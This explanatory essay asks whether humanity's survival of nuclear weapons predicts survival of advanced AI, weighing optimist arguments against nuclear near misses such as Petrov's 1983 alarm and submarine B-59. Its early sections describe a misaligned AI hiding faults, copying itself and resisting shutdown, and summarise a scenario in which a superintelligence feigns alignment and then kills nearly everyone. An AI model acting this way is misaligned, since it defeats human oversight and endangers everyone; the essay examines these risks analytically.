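# Does surviving nuclear weapons show that humanity will survive advanced AI?

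## What is the argument from nuclear survival, and how do pessimists answer it?

The argument from nuclear survival is the claim that humanity's record with nuclear weapons is a reason to expect it to cope with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although nine states now have such weapons. For much of that time, well-informed people expected a nuclear war, and some expected it to end civilisation. People who doubt that AI could destroy humanity often ask why they should believe today's warnings about AI more than the earlier ones about nuclear war.

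The present warnings are mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the system can end up pursuing aims they did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. Developers can find and fix it in a weak system, but a system far more capable than its overseers might hide the fault, copy itself and resist correction, since almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. Here, pessimists are people who think advanced AI carries a substantial risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, and optimists are people who think that risk is small or manageable.

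The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about stories of AI catastrophe, opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI behaves well for long enough that people believe they have solved the alignment problem. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it finds people too much of an obstacle, kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens and hunts down the survivors with drones. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast, has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker's title comes from a comic song about nuclear annihilation that Tom Lehrer was singing in 1959.

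### Three versions of the reassurance

People who appeal to the nuclear record draw different lessons from it. Some are about forecasters, some about institutions, and some about what a society can do once it has decided to act. Each lesson is supported by different evidence and faces different objections.

The American political scientist John Mueller gives the clearest recent statement of the lesson about forecasters in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, an essay of 18 September 2026. Mueller (2026) lists a century of predictions that did not come true. After the gas attacks of the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, but armies almost never used chemical weapons in that war. Soon afterwards H.G. Wells announced that the end of all life was near and inescapable, the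 diplomat Joseph Grew held a war with the Soviet Union to be as certain as anything could be, and the historian Arnold Toynbee saw the two world wars as part of an escalating series that had not yet peaked. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, among the most eminent scholars of international relations, wrote that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. *The Fate of the Earth*, a best-seller of 1982, said that its readers would soon have to choose between extinction and ridding the earth of nuclear weapons.

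None of this happened, and the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. According to Mueller, people shifted their alarm first to Japan, then to China, terrorism, and now AI.

This version of the argument does not depend on nuclear weapons being similar to AI. It generalizes from the record of people who predicted catastrophe, so most of what pessimists say about the distinctive features of AI does not answer it. But Mueller chose these forecasts because they failed, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail. A fair count would also include warnings that came true, such as those of epidemiologists who had predicted a pandemic from a new respiratory virus for years before 2020.

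The forecasts also differ in whether survival can refute them. Morgenthau's forecast was unqualified, so survival refuted it. The AI forecast that Mueller mocks is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, which a safe decade would not refute. Mueller recognises this and complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists will be free to say that they were 90 per cent right. This seems to me a fair complaint about how hard such claims are to test, but a 10 per cent chance of extinction does imply a 90 per cent chance of survival.

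Someone who starts out evenly split between a 10 per cent risk this decade and no risk should still give the risky hypothesis a probability of about 47 per cent after ten safe years.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is usually cited for the view that institutions can manage dangerous technologies. His July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable* argued that people had controlled the dangers of earlier inventions and could do so again. For example, governments responded to car crashes with speed limits, licences and drink-driving laws. Gates used the nuclear example to address a narrower worry, that governments might race one another to build AI for cyberattacks. He wrote that the nonproliferation regime, the treaties and inspections meant to stop more states from getting the bomb, "has prevented the all-out nuclear war that my generation was so afraid of". He therefore suggested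 a global body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

Gates's 2023 essay set aside any AI able to learn any subject or task, and left the question of a "super AI" with its own goals for later. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, nevertheless presented him as dismissing fears that the technology could destroy humanity. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, pointed out the omission and added that Gates had signed a public statement earlier that year which placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The essay is therefore poor support for the idea that institutions would contain a misaligned superintelligence.

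Its causal claim is doubtful too. Gates's generation feared a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and both had large arsenals well before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty may have reduced the number of states that could start a nuclear war, but it is unlikely to be the main reason these two never fought one.

By August 2026 Gates was much gloomier. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) wrote that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. In the essay, as the abridged reprint *Guest essay* shows, he called analogies to the effects of past innovations "misleading", but he meant economic analogies, so the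 essay need not be read as retracting his 2023 argument. The move from farm work to office work took generations and left people with cognitive work to move into, whereas AI can do the cognitive work itself. In early December, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates called the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading".

Gates has not withdrawn the nuclear point, and he relies on it in his August essay. *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto* (Bryan Alexander, 2026) quotes the passage in which Gates asks for a new international organisation for AI with elements of nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

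In 2023 Gates used the precedent as a forecast, writing that the best reason to believe people can manage the risks is that they have done it before. In 2026 he used it as a design for an institution that nobody has built. Scott (2026), in *AI Global Governance Talks More Difficult Than Cold War Nuclear Negotiations*, reported that Gates warned on NBC in September that agreement on AI could be harder to reach than the arms deals of the Cold War. An example of successful control shows that control is possible, but it takes much more to show that control is likely.

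The remaining version of the argument is about restraint. It also appears in Mueller's essay and comes from a *New York Times* editorial of the same morning: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." The nuclear record supports this claim fairly well. The world's stockpile of warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and many states that could have built a bomb chose not to.

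Evidence that societies can restrain a technology once they decide to does not show that they will decide in time. In September 2026, Scott reported that President Trump was calling the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and efforts to limit AI a conspiracy, and was saying that whoever wins AI, wins. The White House and the industry were working on voluntary measures, which Gates dismissed in a *New York Times* interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026): "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" Gates did, however, expect the president to change his mind.

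This version is in some tension with the one about failed forecasts, although Mueller uses both. If societies restrain a danger once they decide to, frightened people may help bring about that decision, and a forecast that failed because people acted on it was useful. Mueller could answer that the great powers had little desire for another world war, with or without nuclear weapons, as he has long argued. But then restraint was easy, and it would be weak evidence about whether governments and companies will restrain a technology they badly want.

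### The pessimists' replies

Pessimists answer that humanity's survival owed much to luck, which makes it a poor guide to the next case. There were several near misses, incidents in which a nuclear detonation or launch became markedly more likely but did not happen. Pessimists also point to differences between nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Few states have ever had the bomb, every bomb needs scarce fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), and a bomb does not act on its own.

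Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book of 2025 has the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have drawn up a longer list of differences. It appears on the book's companion website, under the heading *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, and compares nuclear weapons with superintelligence on ten points. Grouped by kind, they are these:

- Four concern the weapon itself. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, do not replicate themselves, do not improve themselves, and make no plans of their own, so that a country which builds one owns it.
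- One concerns the damage. Most realistic nuclear wars would leave people among the ruins to rebuild.
- Two concern production. No venture-backed companies are multiplying the world's warheads by ten every year, and making one warhead in a laboratory does not let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later.
- One concerns knowledge. Engineers understand the science well enough to calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before they build it.
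- Two concern attitudes. People generally agree that nuclear weapons kill if they go off, and the major powers treat nuclear war as a real possibility and an unacceptable one, not least because leaders know that they and their families could die in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, whereas engineers can learn from a nuclear power plant that explodes. They also consider two ways AI might be the easier problem, but give little weight to either. Developers can ask AI to help align AI, but nobody has a good way to check its answers, so the helper would already have to be very capable and very aligned. Builders could also in principle choose how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they would first have to understand what they were building, which at present they do not.

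The list mixes facts about the industry today, such as the race among venture-backed companies to build AI, with predictions about future systems, such as that AI will be smarter than humanity and impossible to own. An optimist who doubts those predictions can agree that a superintelligence would differ from a bomb in all these ways and still not be worried. The list also makes nuclear weapons look more predictable than they were. The American Castle Bravo test in 1954, for example, yielded about two and a half times what its designers had predicted.

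### When a difference defeats an analogy

Any two things differ in more ways than anyone could list, so each of the ten differences counts against the argument only if it undermines the inference from surviving nuclear weapons to surviving AI. Philosophers have studied the general problem of which differences undermine such inferences.

An argument by analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. It concludes that because the two share some features, the target probably also has a further feature of the source. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote the standard modern treatment in the 1960s, distinguished two kinds of relation in these arguments. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between source and target. Vertical relations connect the known features within each case to the further feature. For Hesse, a good analogy needs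 a causal vertical relation, and it fails if the features that produce the further feature in the source are known to be missing from the target. Paul Bartha, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on analogy, sets a similar but more general test. The arguer must be able to state the connection that holds in the source, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

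For example, chocolate is safe for children because they quickly break down theobromine, a stimulant in it. Dogs break it down much more slowly, so we can't infer from children's safety that chocolate is safe for dogs. Dogs also differ from children in having fur and four legs, but those differences don't affect the inference.

The argument from nuclear survival compares the nuclear age with the arrival of advanced AI. Both involve a dangerous technology, rivalry between states and alarmed experts, and the inference is that humanity will survive AI as it has survived nuclear weapons. A difference between the two cases is relevant if it bears on what caused the good nuclear outcome. Possible causes include deterrence (preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation), the small number of states with the bomb, the scarcity of fissile material, and leaders' fear of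 nuclear war. If the main cause was luck, there is hardly any causal relation to carry over to AI, and the analogy is weak even before any differences are considered.

The ten contrasts vary in how well they meet this test. If deterrence kept the peace, it clearly matters that a bomb makes no plans, because deterrence works on whoever decides to attack, and in the pessimists' scenario that is the AI. The two contrasts about production matter to the extent that scarcity and small numbers helped. The contrast about survivors is about the severity of a failure rather than its likelihood. The prospect of no survivors could even make failure less likely, since leaders who believed that a failure would kill everyone, including themselves, would have more reason to be careful than Cold War leaders had. Knowledge of the physics probably helped prevent accidental explosions, but it had little to do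 with whether anyone chose to launch.

The contrasts in attitudes are the least fixed, because attitudes can change even if the technology does not. Fear of nuclear war may well have helped prevent one, so a world that does not fear AI in the same way lacks something that may have mattered a great deal. But each government that comes to share the pessimists' alarm weakens this part of their case against the precedent and strengthens the claim about restraint.

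The same test applies to Mueller's induction, which relies on failed forecasts rather than survival. If those forecasts failed because people who foresee catastrophe tend to exaggerate, forecasts about AI may well be exaggerated too. But if the danger was real and the world avoided it through care or luck, the failed forecasts are no reason to discount the next warning.

All of these replies have a limit, because showing that an analogy fails removes a reason for confidence without supplying a reason for fear. The chocolate argument is also a bad one for grapes. Grapes do harm dogs, but showing that takes separate evidence.

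### An illustrative calculation

A toy calculation shows how much the replies can achieve. The numbers are invented and estimate nothing. Let *t* be the credence that the causes of nuclear survival also operate for AI. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if they do, and *b* the chance if they do not. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*.

The luck reply is that, even with the same causes at work, the outcome was less assured than it looks in hindsight, which lowers *a*. The difference replies lower *t*.

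| Case | *t* | *a* | *b* | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.845 |
| After the luck reply | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.815 |
| After the difference replies | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.815 |
| After both | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.805 |
| Starting point, with a lower *b* | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.635 |

With these figures, each reply alone lowers the optimist's total by three percentage points. Together they lower it by four, not six, because learning that the nuclear causes were unreliable matters less to someone who already doubts that they apply to AI. The difference replies cannot push the total below *b*, since even at *t* = 0 it is 0.8. Lowering *b* to 0.5 reduces the total by 21 points. The nuclear record provides almost no evidence about the matters *b* depends on, such as how hard alignment is and how fast AI will improve.

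The replies can also work against each other. Suppose a pessimist attributes so much of our nuclear survival to luck that *a* falls to 0.7, below *b*. The total at *t* = 0.3 is then 0.77. If the pessimist then argues that AI is nothing like the bomb, and *t* falls to 0.1, the total rises to 0.79. Someone who thinks the safeguards of the nuclear age were worse than whatever AI would have instead should be more optimistic if AI is different.

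Few pessimists are in that position, because most put *b* very low. A pessimist who sets *b* at 0.05 and *a* at 0.85 gives humanity a 13 per cent chance of surviving if *t* is 0.1, and a 29 per cent chance if *t* is 0.3. The same change in *t* moves the estimate of the optimist at the starting point by only three percentage points. The nuclear precedent therefore affects pessimists' estimates most, although they are the least inclined to accept it, and those estimates depend heavily on what kept the peace and whether any of it carries over to AI.

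## How close did the world come to nuclear war?

Pessimists who put humanity's survival down to luck are usually thinking of incidents such as the night a Soviet officer decided that a warning of American missiles was false. Two reviews of these incidents reached opposite conclusions. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), from the London think tank Chatham House, described thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that people have probably underestimated the risk of nuclear use. *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), by the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that none had come close to nuclear war, because the people in charge had nearly always been careful.

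The two disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Chatham House also found that individuals had so far erred on the side of caution, often by breaking protocol, but it worried that nobody could count on this continuing. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether having a careful person in the right place counts as luck.

### Luck and safeguards

Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, attributed the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis to "plain dumb luck" (Nautilus, *Why Hasn’t the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?*, 2015). Almost anything that turns out well can look lucky afterwards, so the claim needs a definition of luck. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, has done the most to supply one. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) argued that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger,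 and *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) set out a concept of nuclear luck. On Pelopidas's account, people escaped a nuclear explosion by luck if the outcome depended on factors outside anyone's control, such as the weather, or on control failing, as when a soldier disobeys a launch order.

The second half of the definition is more contentious. In the mid-1970s a malfunction ordered about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. According to Pavel Podvig, in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), only one obeyed. The others saw that the order was a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Under Pelopidas's definition this was luck, because control failed. But officers at nearly all the centres made the same sensible decision, and someone who knew them could have predicted it, so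 it looks more like an unwritten safeguard.

A useful test of a close call is whether it would have ended much the same way with another competent person in the post. If so, the system was fairly safe, even if its rules were bad. If the outcome depended on who happened to be there, it is fair to call it luck.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on night duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow, covering for someone else. The centre received data from Oko, a set of satellites that watched the United States for missile launches. The Soviet military had accepted Oko for service only nine months earlier. It was a bad time for a false alarm, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Europe.

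Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the detection as highly reliable. It then reported more launches, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK" (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's account). In all, the computer reported five intercontinental missiles.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no faults, but the picture from the satellite's sensors showed no missiles. Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he thought an attack out of the blue unlikely even that autumn. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. None of this was conclusive, but he reported the alarm as false. He told the BBC that nobody could have corrected him if he had been wrong. The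 absence of explosions proved him right 15 to 20 minutes later. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork.

In Podvig's reconstruction, the computer forwarded the alarm automatically, apparently all the way to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain. Moscow would have heard of the alarm whatever Petrov did, but his assessment influenced how Moscow interpreted it. Many popular accounts instead say that he kept the alarm from his superiors. The Arms Control Association, for instance, says he refused to pass it to Moscow.

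For a launch to follow, several other people would have had to act:

1. The command post of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and the command post of the General Staff would all have had to take the alarm for real.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff would have had to connect the country's leaders in a conference call. Podvig believes it had to include the general secretary, then Yuri Andropov, as well as the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
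3. The leaders would have had to agree on a "preliminary command". This launches nothing. In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command opened the channels for one.
4. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally in the form of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only after that could the leaders have ordered a launch, and they could still have decided against it.

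Since the five missiles did not exist, the process would have stopped at the fourth step. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig told Korducki. The Soviet Union had considered launching on warning, before any enemy warhead landed, and had rejected it. Its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough, and its planners were confident that enough Soviet missiles would survive to retaliate.

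Not everyone accepts this. Nautilus quotes Bruce Blair, an American authority on nuclear command and former missile launch officer, as saying that the Soviet Union was on "hair-trigger alert" and that Petrov's false alarm was "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". In November 2025, the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that campaigns for the release of secret documents, published a previously unpublished CIA report, which it reads as confirming that the Soviet Union had a doctrine of launch on warning. However, the passages it quotes are mostly about pre-emption, meaning a massive first strike once Soviet leaders judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. A state could plan for that and still refuse to launch on a warning from a new satellite alone.

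Podvig's evidence is limited because hardly any Soviet documents about accidents are available, and he relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also grants that the Soviet system was technically capable of launching on warning. But the way Soviet commanders responded to other false alarms supports him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran training data through the live computer, without telling anyone, to show off the system to a visiting party official. The data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a station processed an American missile trajectory meant for calibration as if it were real. Nobody began the launch procedure on either occasion.

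The 1983 alarm is therefore much weaker evidence for luck than its fame suggests. Chatham House itself has since described the danger as a preliminary command, which would have readied the system for a launch order. That command would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed one barrier to a launch by giving a reserve command post the authority to order one if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. This reassurance is also specific to 1983. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed for a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a missile launch, although Podvig doubts that the underlying procedures have changed much.

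### Was Petrov's judgement luck?

There is a good case for calling Petrov's decision a safeguard. The designers had given the crew a picture to compare with the computer's result. Petrov knew from his training what a real attack would look like, and the people who worked with the warning system generally distrusted it. Podvig says the system's poor reliability helped reduce the danger, because operators were quick to suspect a fault.

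However, Petrov was on duty only because of a shift change, and he later said that colleagues with a purely military training might have followed protocol. He also believed that if he had reported a real attack, nobody above him "would have said a word against it", according to an interview quoted in an article posted by the National Security Archive. If he was right, the command posts above him offered less protection than they seem to. Suppose that each of the three higher posts would have missed a false alarm one time in five. If they judged independently, all three would have missed it in fewer than one case in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), but if each simply relied on the report from below, all three would almost certainly have missed it.

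How the alarm looked in Moscow depended partly on which officer was on duty, so luck played some part. But who was on duty probably did not affect whether missiles were launched, because the wait for explosions did not depend on anyone's opinion of the satellite data. Petrov's decision was still admirable, because he did not know how much depended on him and was contradicting a computer system of which the Soviet military was very proud.

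### Submarine B-59 and the Goldsboro bombs

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships blockading Cuba found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would use such signals, but nobody had told the submarine crews. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, and its officers could not reach Moscow by radio. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded him to wait for instructions, perhaps with help from the political officer, and the submarine surfaced.

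There is good evidence that this was close. According to Chatham House, if depth charges breached the hull, the captains had permission to use the torpedoes without asking Moscow. Podvig notes that the navy handed nuclear torpedoes to the crews when ships sailed and that Soviet weapons did not yet have locks. On the other submarines in the group, the captain and the political officer could decide together to fire. On B-59 three officers had to agree, and the third was Arkhipov, who as the brigade's chief of staff could have sailed in any of the four boats.

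The main reason for doubt is that the story of the underwater quarrel depends heavily on Orlov, whose recollections appeared forty years later. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it firing their guns and the captain might have taken this for an attack. The popular version, in which two officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov vetoed it, is simpler than Orlov's, in which an exhausted captain lost his temper and then calmed down. An order to prepare a torpedo also didn't necessarily mean that a captain intended to fire it. The captain of another submarine, B-130, gave such an order mainly because he feared that his political officer would otherwise report him as reluctant.

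Even with these caveats, B-59 supports the luck reply better than any other incident here. Savitsky had the weapon, a plausible reason to think he was at war, and no way to check. Different officers might not have behaved as well. We don't know how the United States would have responded to losing a warship to a nuclear torpedo, but it was already preparing to invade Cuba.

In January 1961, a hydrogen bomb came close to exploding by accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina. An American B-52 on airborne alert sprang a fuel leak and broke up in the air, and two bombs of nearly four megatons each fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, as it would in a deliberate drop. That bomb went through most of its arming sequence and sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. It did not explode because one switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a safety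 engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' non-nuclear parts, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that only this low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have turned it.

The switch was a safety device, and it worked. The second bomb looked more alarming because searchers found its switch pointing to "arm", but investigators concluded that the impact had moved the indicator without closing the circuit. Switches of that kind were not dependable, though. Another Sandia engineer later recalled some thirty incidents in which they had moved by accident. Chatham House reports that in 1957 the American military had proposed that the chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding accidentally over its ten-year life should be below one in ten million. A bomb that depended on a single switch with that history did not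 meet that standard.

Goldsboro is thus strong evidence that luck helped prevent an accidental explosion, but much weaker evidence that the world came close to nuclear war. Podvig thinks an accidental detonation probably would not have led to escalation in most cases, and American officials would have known that one of their own bombers had just crashed there.

### Training tapes and the limits of safety

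On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Bomber crews got ready to take off. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles and called off the alarm. Someone had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to ask what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents.

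Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that no other system had detected anything. The Arms Control Association links these calls to the false alarm caused by test data, and adds that Brzezinski intended to recommend retaliation. Chatham House dates them to 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Historians therefore cannot be sure which alarm nearly reached Carter.

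Both American alarms ended because officers checked other sensors, as procedure required, and those sensors did not confirm an attack. Any competent officer would probably have done the same, so the outcome was mostly the result of a working safeguard. But the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, kept the option of launching its missiles before enemy warheads landed. If a false alarm had passed the checks, a president would have faced time pressure that Soviet procedure largely removed. The American alarms were therefore arguably more dangerous than Petrov's, although far fewer people have heard of them.

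The political scientist Scott Sagan used incidents of this kind to test whether organisations can operate dangerous technologies almost without serious accidents. Some researchers had concluded from studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control that they can, if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people thoroughly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex (parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw) and tightly coupled (one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene).

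American nuclear forces should have supported the first group's view, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. But in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents in their records and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Each of the recommended remedies had failed somewhere. Leaders wanted safety, but they also wanted forces that were ready to fight. On the day of the B-59 incident, for example, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Alaskan command sent two fighters to escort it home. The fighters carried nuclear missiles because of the alert, and Sagan found that each lone pilot's discipline was the only remaining control on their use.

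Both sides also learned poorly from their mistakes. The day after that flight, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida, because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Seventeen years later NORAD also mistook test data for an attack, and the Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake in 1978. In each case the false alarm came from a measure meant to make the system reliable, since operators need realistic exercises to get good at spotting attacks. Secrecy prevented each side from learning from the other.

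None of these accidents led to a nuclear explosion, let alone a war, which is the obvious objection to Sagan. He did show that good management cannot prevent false alarms. But whether a false alarm can become a war depends on what has to happen between the warning and the launch, and the Soviet case counts against the most pessimistic reading. The Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before launching, which loosened the coupling between warning and launch, where it mattered most. It chose this plan deliberately, though more for military reasons than for safety, and the protection did not depend on luck.

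### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for going to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the best-known version, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. That version comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled telegrams from Moscow about an American alert and linked them to RYaN, a Soviet bloc project for detecting preparations for a surprise attack.

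The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), searched East German, Czechoslovak and other archives and found no such panic. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its staff did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but it spent its first meeting after Able Archer on domestic business. Some Soviet forces did go on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Miles adds that the General Staff accepted Petrov's verdict at once, which would be surprising if they expected an American attack.

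Evidence on the other side has continued to appear. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". In February 2021 the State Department published a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US air forces in Europe during the exercise. The memorandum described an alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army that, as the National Security Archive highlighted, "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Miles was not persuaded, and the next month he published an essay, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. In 2025 the State Department removed the memorandum and related pages from its official history without explanation, and the Archive put them back online. The Archive also added an analysis from February 1984 in which the Soviet General Staff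 complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from real preparations for war.

These findings conflict less than the dispute over them suggests. Miles's evidence is mostly about the leadership, and it makes a decision in Moscow to strike first look very unlikely. The American documents are mostly about air units in central Europe, whose commanders may have prepared for war without the Politburo considering it. The General Staff analysis shows that the military disliked that year's exercises, but it describes no crisis in November. In the report that the Archive published with this analysis, the CIA acknowledged that it did not know how far the war scare reflected real fear.

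The remaining danger was that each side's alert might have led the other to raise its own. Perroots saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the 1990 inquiry found he had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Two senior CIA officials conceded in 1989 that "another officer in his position" might have recommended an alert, with serious consequences, which strongly suggests that it mattered who held the post. Able Archer therefore gives the luck reply some support, but only for an early stage of escalation, still far from nuclear war. Some of the restraint was also deliberate, since the White House had kept the president and other senior figures out of the exercise to avoid alarming Moscow.

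Near misses can also make later ones less likely. On 18 November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos (2026) argues that the two scares of 1983 made decision-makers more careful. If so, the safety of the following years was partly a result of those scares, and not only of further good luck.

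### What secrecy leaves unknown

These judgements all depend on what governments have released and witnesses have chosen to tell. Chatham House warns that the known cases could be all of them or only part of a much larger number. Very little is public about China or North Korea, and the United States and Britain look accident-prone partly because they have disclosed more. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, but says some incidents may have gone unreported, for example during the hurried return of thousands of warheads to Russia around the collapse of the Soviet Union. This uncertainty is one of several problems with estimating a yearly risk of war from the known cases.

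Information that is still secret could make these incidents look less dangerous as well as more. The Soviet Union never told the United States that it planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, so outsiders who assumed it would launch on warning probably overestimated the danger of the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled. Witness accounts may also err in either direction, because a defector gains by claiming to have averted a catastrophe and Soviet generals had their own reasons to deny that they had ever been frightened. The KGB's archives, which might settle how much the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed Soviet leaders, have never been generally open to researchers.

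## What does eighty years without nuclear war prove?

Eighty-one years have passed since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. That is reassuring only to the extent that such a run would have been unlikely if the danger had been high. If nuclear war has the same probability *p* every year, independent of other years, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 clean years |
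|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is evidence against the gloomiest forecasts. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, war would be more likely than not within seven years, and the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be about one in 5,000. As Mueller says, anyone who put the risk that high in the 1950s was almost certainly wrong. But the record gives little basis for choosing between a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and one of 1 per cent. Over a lifetime of 85 years, the lower figure gives an 8 per cent chance of nuclear war and the higher one 57 per cent. Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a risk of one in a thousand each year adds up. Over a thousand years, it comes to 63 per cent.

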